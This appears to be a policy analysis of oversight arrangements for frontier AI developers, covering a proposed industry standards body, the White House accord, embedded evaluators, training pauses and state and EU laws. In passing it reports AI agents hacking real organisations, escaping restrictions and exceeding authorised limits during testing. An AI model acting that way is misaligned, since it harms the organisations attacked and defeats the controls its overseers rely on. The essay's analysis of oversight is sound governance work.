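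As of 4 December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch. One AI news aggregator said in October that the Authority had formally launched, but no company or established news organisation seems to have confirmed it. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

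Wallstreetcn lists four functions for the Authority:

- supporting third-party tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The third could be surprisingly useful, because many of those promises are too vague for anyone to check. Certification might have prevented some of the accidents of 2026. If Irregular had needed to prove that its test environment was cut off from the internet before working for Anthropic, the two companies would probably have discovered their misunderstanding before Claude broke into three real organisations. Incident rules would help less if they covered only reports to the Authority, because OpenAI's longest known reporting delay was in telling a victim.

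The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt, with good reason, that it has the resources. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings, and its officials now report informally to a White House office. A well-funded industry body could run tests that the centre can't afford, but the government would then depend on the industry's results and have little ability to repeat them.

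Membership is also undecided. The working group does not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weights developers, though the Authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, so three companies would help decide when their competitors are tested. Some people in the industry fear that this would become a barrier to entry.

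Candidates to lead the Authority have included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but METR evaluates models and might want the Authority to certify it, and Christiano has a duty to an organisation tied to one of the founders. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, so the names show only the kind of person it wanted.

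The companies had first sought a body with federal oversight, but lost that prospect when the White House order stalled. Altman said that the leading developers would have to create a safety standards body even without government support. That is sensible if the alternative is no common standard at all, but such a body would lack the federal oversight that gives FINRA most of its power.

### How much like FINRA?

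Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have. FINRA's powers come from federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and hears appeals from the firms and people FINRA punishes. FINRA can demand records and testimony from any member, and someone who refuses can lose the right to work in the securities industry.

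| Feature | FINRA | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every broker dealing with the public | Undecided, with three founders |
| Supervision | The SEC approves rules and can sanction FINRA itself | No government oversight |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, expulsions and lifetime bars | None announced |
| Access to records | Compulsory | Undecided |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then the courts | None announced |
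| Board | More members from outside the industry than inside it | Undecided |

FINRA uses these powers regularly. In 2018 it expelled 16 of its roughly 3,600 member firms, barred 386 people and imposed $61 million in fines. In 2016 it expelled 24 firms and imposed about $174 million in fines. The drop could mean that brokers were behaving better or that FINRA became more lenient, and it's impossible to tell which from the figures alone. FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. The fine equalled about 6% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

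FINRA has been able to punish the firms that fund it because they can't leave and stay in business, whereas a founder of the Authority could. FINRA also has so many members that it can expel 16 firms and keep more than 99% of its membership. If the Authority expelled Google, it would lose a third of its founders and a large part of its budget. Expulsion is therefore not a believable threat unless customers, insurers or a law penalise a developer for not being a member.

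FINRA also has serious critics. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers working between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Many offenders therefore stay at work despite inspections, fines and a public register. This doesn't show that FINRA failed, because some misconduct would have gone unrecorded without it.

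A regulator of brokers can tolerate that record because most of the harm is small and customers can often get their money back. It also sees enough cases each year to learn which rules work. An AI body might not have clear evidence that a rule is bad until there is a disaster.

Other critics object that FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution required this. If Congress ever made membership of the Authority compulsory, it would probably have to give a government agency similar control over expulsions, so the companies can keep the Authority free of government supervision only while membership is voluntary.

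### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a different kind of arrangement. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". News reports have used both names for the same document.

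Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House gathering, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*, but neither company is among the signatories. Each company that signed agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking outside systems.
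2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, including a promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents, and the fourth would let an auditor report to someone else if managers ignored a warning. A board committee that had to see alerts like OpenAI's of 27 June might have asked harder questions.

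The accord leaves out nearly everything that would let an outsider check compliance. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is 308 words long and sets no deadlines and no consequences for a company that breaks its promise, according to *Incumbent Advantage* on the opinion blog AI Central. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Associated Press reported that nearly six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

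AI Central also argues that every signatory already had all four layers, which would mean the accord adds nothing. The claim is plausible for OpenAI, whose board has had a safety committee since 2024, but less so for xAI, whose safety framework got a D from the Future of Life Institute. The accord could make some difference to the weakest signatories. The blog exaggerates when it says the accord is weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed new government oversight, so an agreement that needed their signatures was bound to be weaker than what Amodei wanted.

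Zuckerberg got much of what he had argued for. The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which largely fits his objection to industry-wide standards. But it also commits Meta to regular meetings to write such standards. He called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he told reporters it was only a start.

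The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, was also broadly supportive. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described the commitment as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions unanswered. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

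In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed another set of pledges, the Paris call for AI safety and security. It commits companies to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when they go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories, but says that Google and Meta had not signed and that enforcement was unclear. Cohere's signature supports its chief executive's claim that he objects to who writes the rules rather than to the rules themselves.

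On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that agreed to them. The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

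Anthropic and OpenAI have thus joined three sets of commitments in under ten weeks, but an outsider cannot easily tell what either company did differently afterwards. An earlier arrangement was even harder to check. In August the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not published it.

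### Evaluators inside the company

The most promising voluntary idea came from Amodei's September essay, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

An ordinary evaluator receives a finished model, tests it for a few weeks and writes a report. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read test logs and see how staff respond to an alarm. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have objected when staff let the cybersecurity test continue, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluator might have agreed with the staff, but would have had less reason to protect the schedule.

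Nuclear power has long had a version of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at American reactors and moves each one after no more than seven years, so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The plant's owner cannot dismiss them or choose which rooms they see. The Associated Press points out that AI companies, by contrast, can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. An evaluator that depends on one developer for a large contract might be slow to report something that would embarrass that developer.

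There is little evidence yet of how embedding works in practice. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published terms covering what embedded evaluators may see, whom they may tell and who can remove them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, but chose which seven days they could examine. Anthropic discussed giving METR the full transcripts of its own incidents, which would be closer to what Amodei described.

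AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand testimony from METR as well as from the companies. The testimony would help the public learn what happened, but the prospect of it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep evaluators away from embarrassing records. A law could settle this by specifying which findings evaluators must pass on and how officials may use them.

### Training pauses

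Developers have also slowed down without waiting for a joint body. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in August the company imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after another agent escaped its restrictions, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

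Giving up a flagship launch is a large sacrifice, so these decisions are better evidence of caution than another signature would be. But they are weak evidence that a safety body works, because no such body required them. They also raise the standard a future Authority would have to meet. If it took credit for a two-week pause, a fair observer would have to ask whether the company would have paused anyway, as OpenAI did in August.

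None of this was the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed, because rivals carried on. Within a week of OpenAI's September announcement, Google unveiled a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google's model may not have had a comparable problem, but there was no agreed procedure for finding out. By November outside testers were evaluating GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's pauses did not delay a successor for long.

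Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for most of it. A developer could announce a pause in one kind of training and use the same computers for another kind. An auditor with access to computing-use records could check for this without seeing the model, since a training run on thousands of chips leaves a large and fairly distinctive record.

### Rules with a law behind them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's promises about its own conduct legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, explain any material change to it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents from small competitors. From 2027, the office will publish yearly summaries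 that combine the incidents and omit company names.

Companies still write their own frameworks, so a developer can comply by promising little. The law's definition of a critical incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualified.

Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether developers follow their frameworks, even if those frameworks are lax. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. In the usual version of this idea, a government agency licenses private inspectors and developers hire one of them. Competition between inspectors could improve the tests, because a small firm with a better method could enter the market. It could also make the tests more lenient if developers hire whoever is easiest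 to satisfy, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agency would therefore need to re-examine a sample of models itself and withdraw licences from inspectors that missed serious problems.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the most power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is almost no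 record of their use.

#### Deadlines

Reporting rules would have mattered most in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. The table starts from that date and shows when each rule would have required a report if it had applied.

| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
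| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| None (what OpenAI did) | 29 days | 10 September |

Even the longest of these deadlines would have come two weeks earlier. But the reports go to officials in New York, Brussels or California, who would then have had to tell Australia. It is also unclear how far these duties cover a model still in training or testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they caused the trouble. A rule written for the 2026 incidents would cover models at every stage and require the developer to tell the victim first.

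#### Penalties

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion would gain $50 million by skipping some tests and launching early, and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine deters it only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

0.2 × fine > $50 million, so the fine must exceed $250 million

Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which such a company earns in about 13 minutes. At the same odds of detection, that fine would deter only violations worth less than $200,000 to the company. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion in this example, which would be enough. A case in California could also hurt a company through bad publicity or by helping someone sue it, so the real deterrent is larger than the fine. But a $1 million penalty probably won't persuade a company to delay a flagship model.

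#### Who wants a law?

Several developers say they want a law. According to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI security. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI again called for a durable American framework and a stronger federal testing centre. It also backed Appia, a separate project to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. A company that asks for a law has its own idea of what the law should contain, so the details will be more informative than the request itself.

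Safety campaigners want a regulator to set the standards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would have the regulator draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set. That rule addresses a real problem, since developers have weakened their pledges to pause. But it could also lock in a useless test, so the regulator would need the power to replace tests with better ones. In an emergency that the rules did not cover, the government could intervene at once, subject to quick court review.

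Federal action looks unlikely soon. Trump opposes legislation, and Duball reports that the Speaker of the House called consensus "elusive". The accord says it may make sense to turn its four layers into law over time. If Congress did only that, it would make the signatories' current practice the national standard.

Other governments have their own plans. After the Medicare breach, Australia plans compulsory safety and security protections for frontier AI. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate. A country that hosts few developers can still set conditions for selling models to its citizens, as the EU does, though a small market gives it less bargaining power.

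### The designs against the four tests

Most of these arrangements have little track record, so the verdicts below are based mainly on their design and could change quickly. The Authority would do much better if its founders gave an outside auditor full access and published the results, and the EU's rules would do worse if the Commission never used its powers.

| Design | Additionality | Adequacy | Verifiability | Net effect |
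|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, as reported | Possible, through common incident rules and certified auditors | Doubtful without penalties or wider membership | Undecided | Could help safety, but could also exclude smaller and open-weights developers |
| White House accord | Slight, mostly for the weakest signatories | Fail | Fail, with no duty to publish and no announced monitoring | Harmful if it replaces a stronger law |
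| Embedded evaluators | Good if they see training and test records | Limited to companies that invite them | Partial while companies can restrict or dismiss them | Probably positive |
| Companies' own pauses | Real caution, but no credit to a joint body | Low, since rivals carry on | Weak without records of computing use | Probably positive |
| California's SB 53 | Some, by making companies follow their frameworks | Low, because companies write the frameworks and fines are small | Partial, through reports to the state | Probably positive, with small companies spared the main duties |
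| Compulsory audits, as in Illinois's SB 315 | Likely where companies now skip promised checks | Moderate at best unless auditors also judge the framework | Good if companies can't shop for lenient auditors | Positive if smaller developers can afford them |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Likely, because regulators can compel changes | Potentially high, but untested | Good in principle, since the Commission can evaluate models itself | Probably positive, at a higher cost of compliance |
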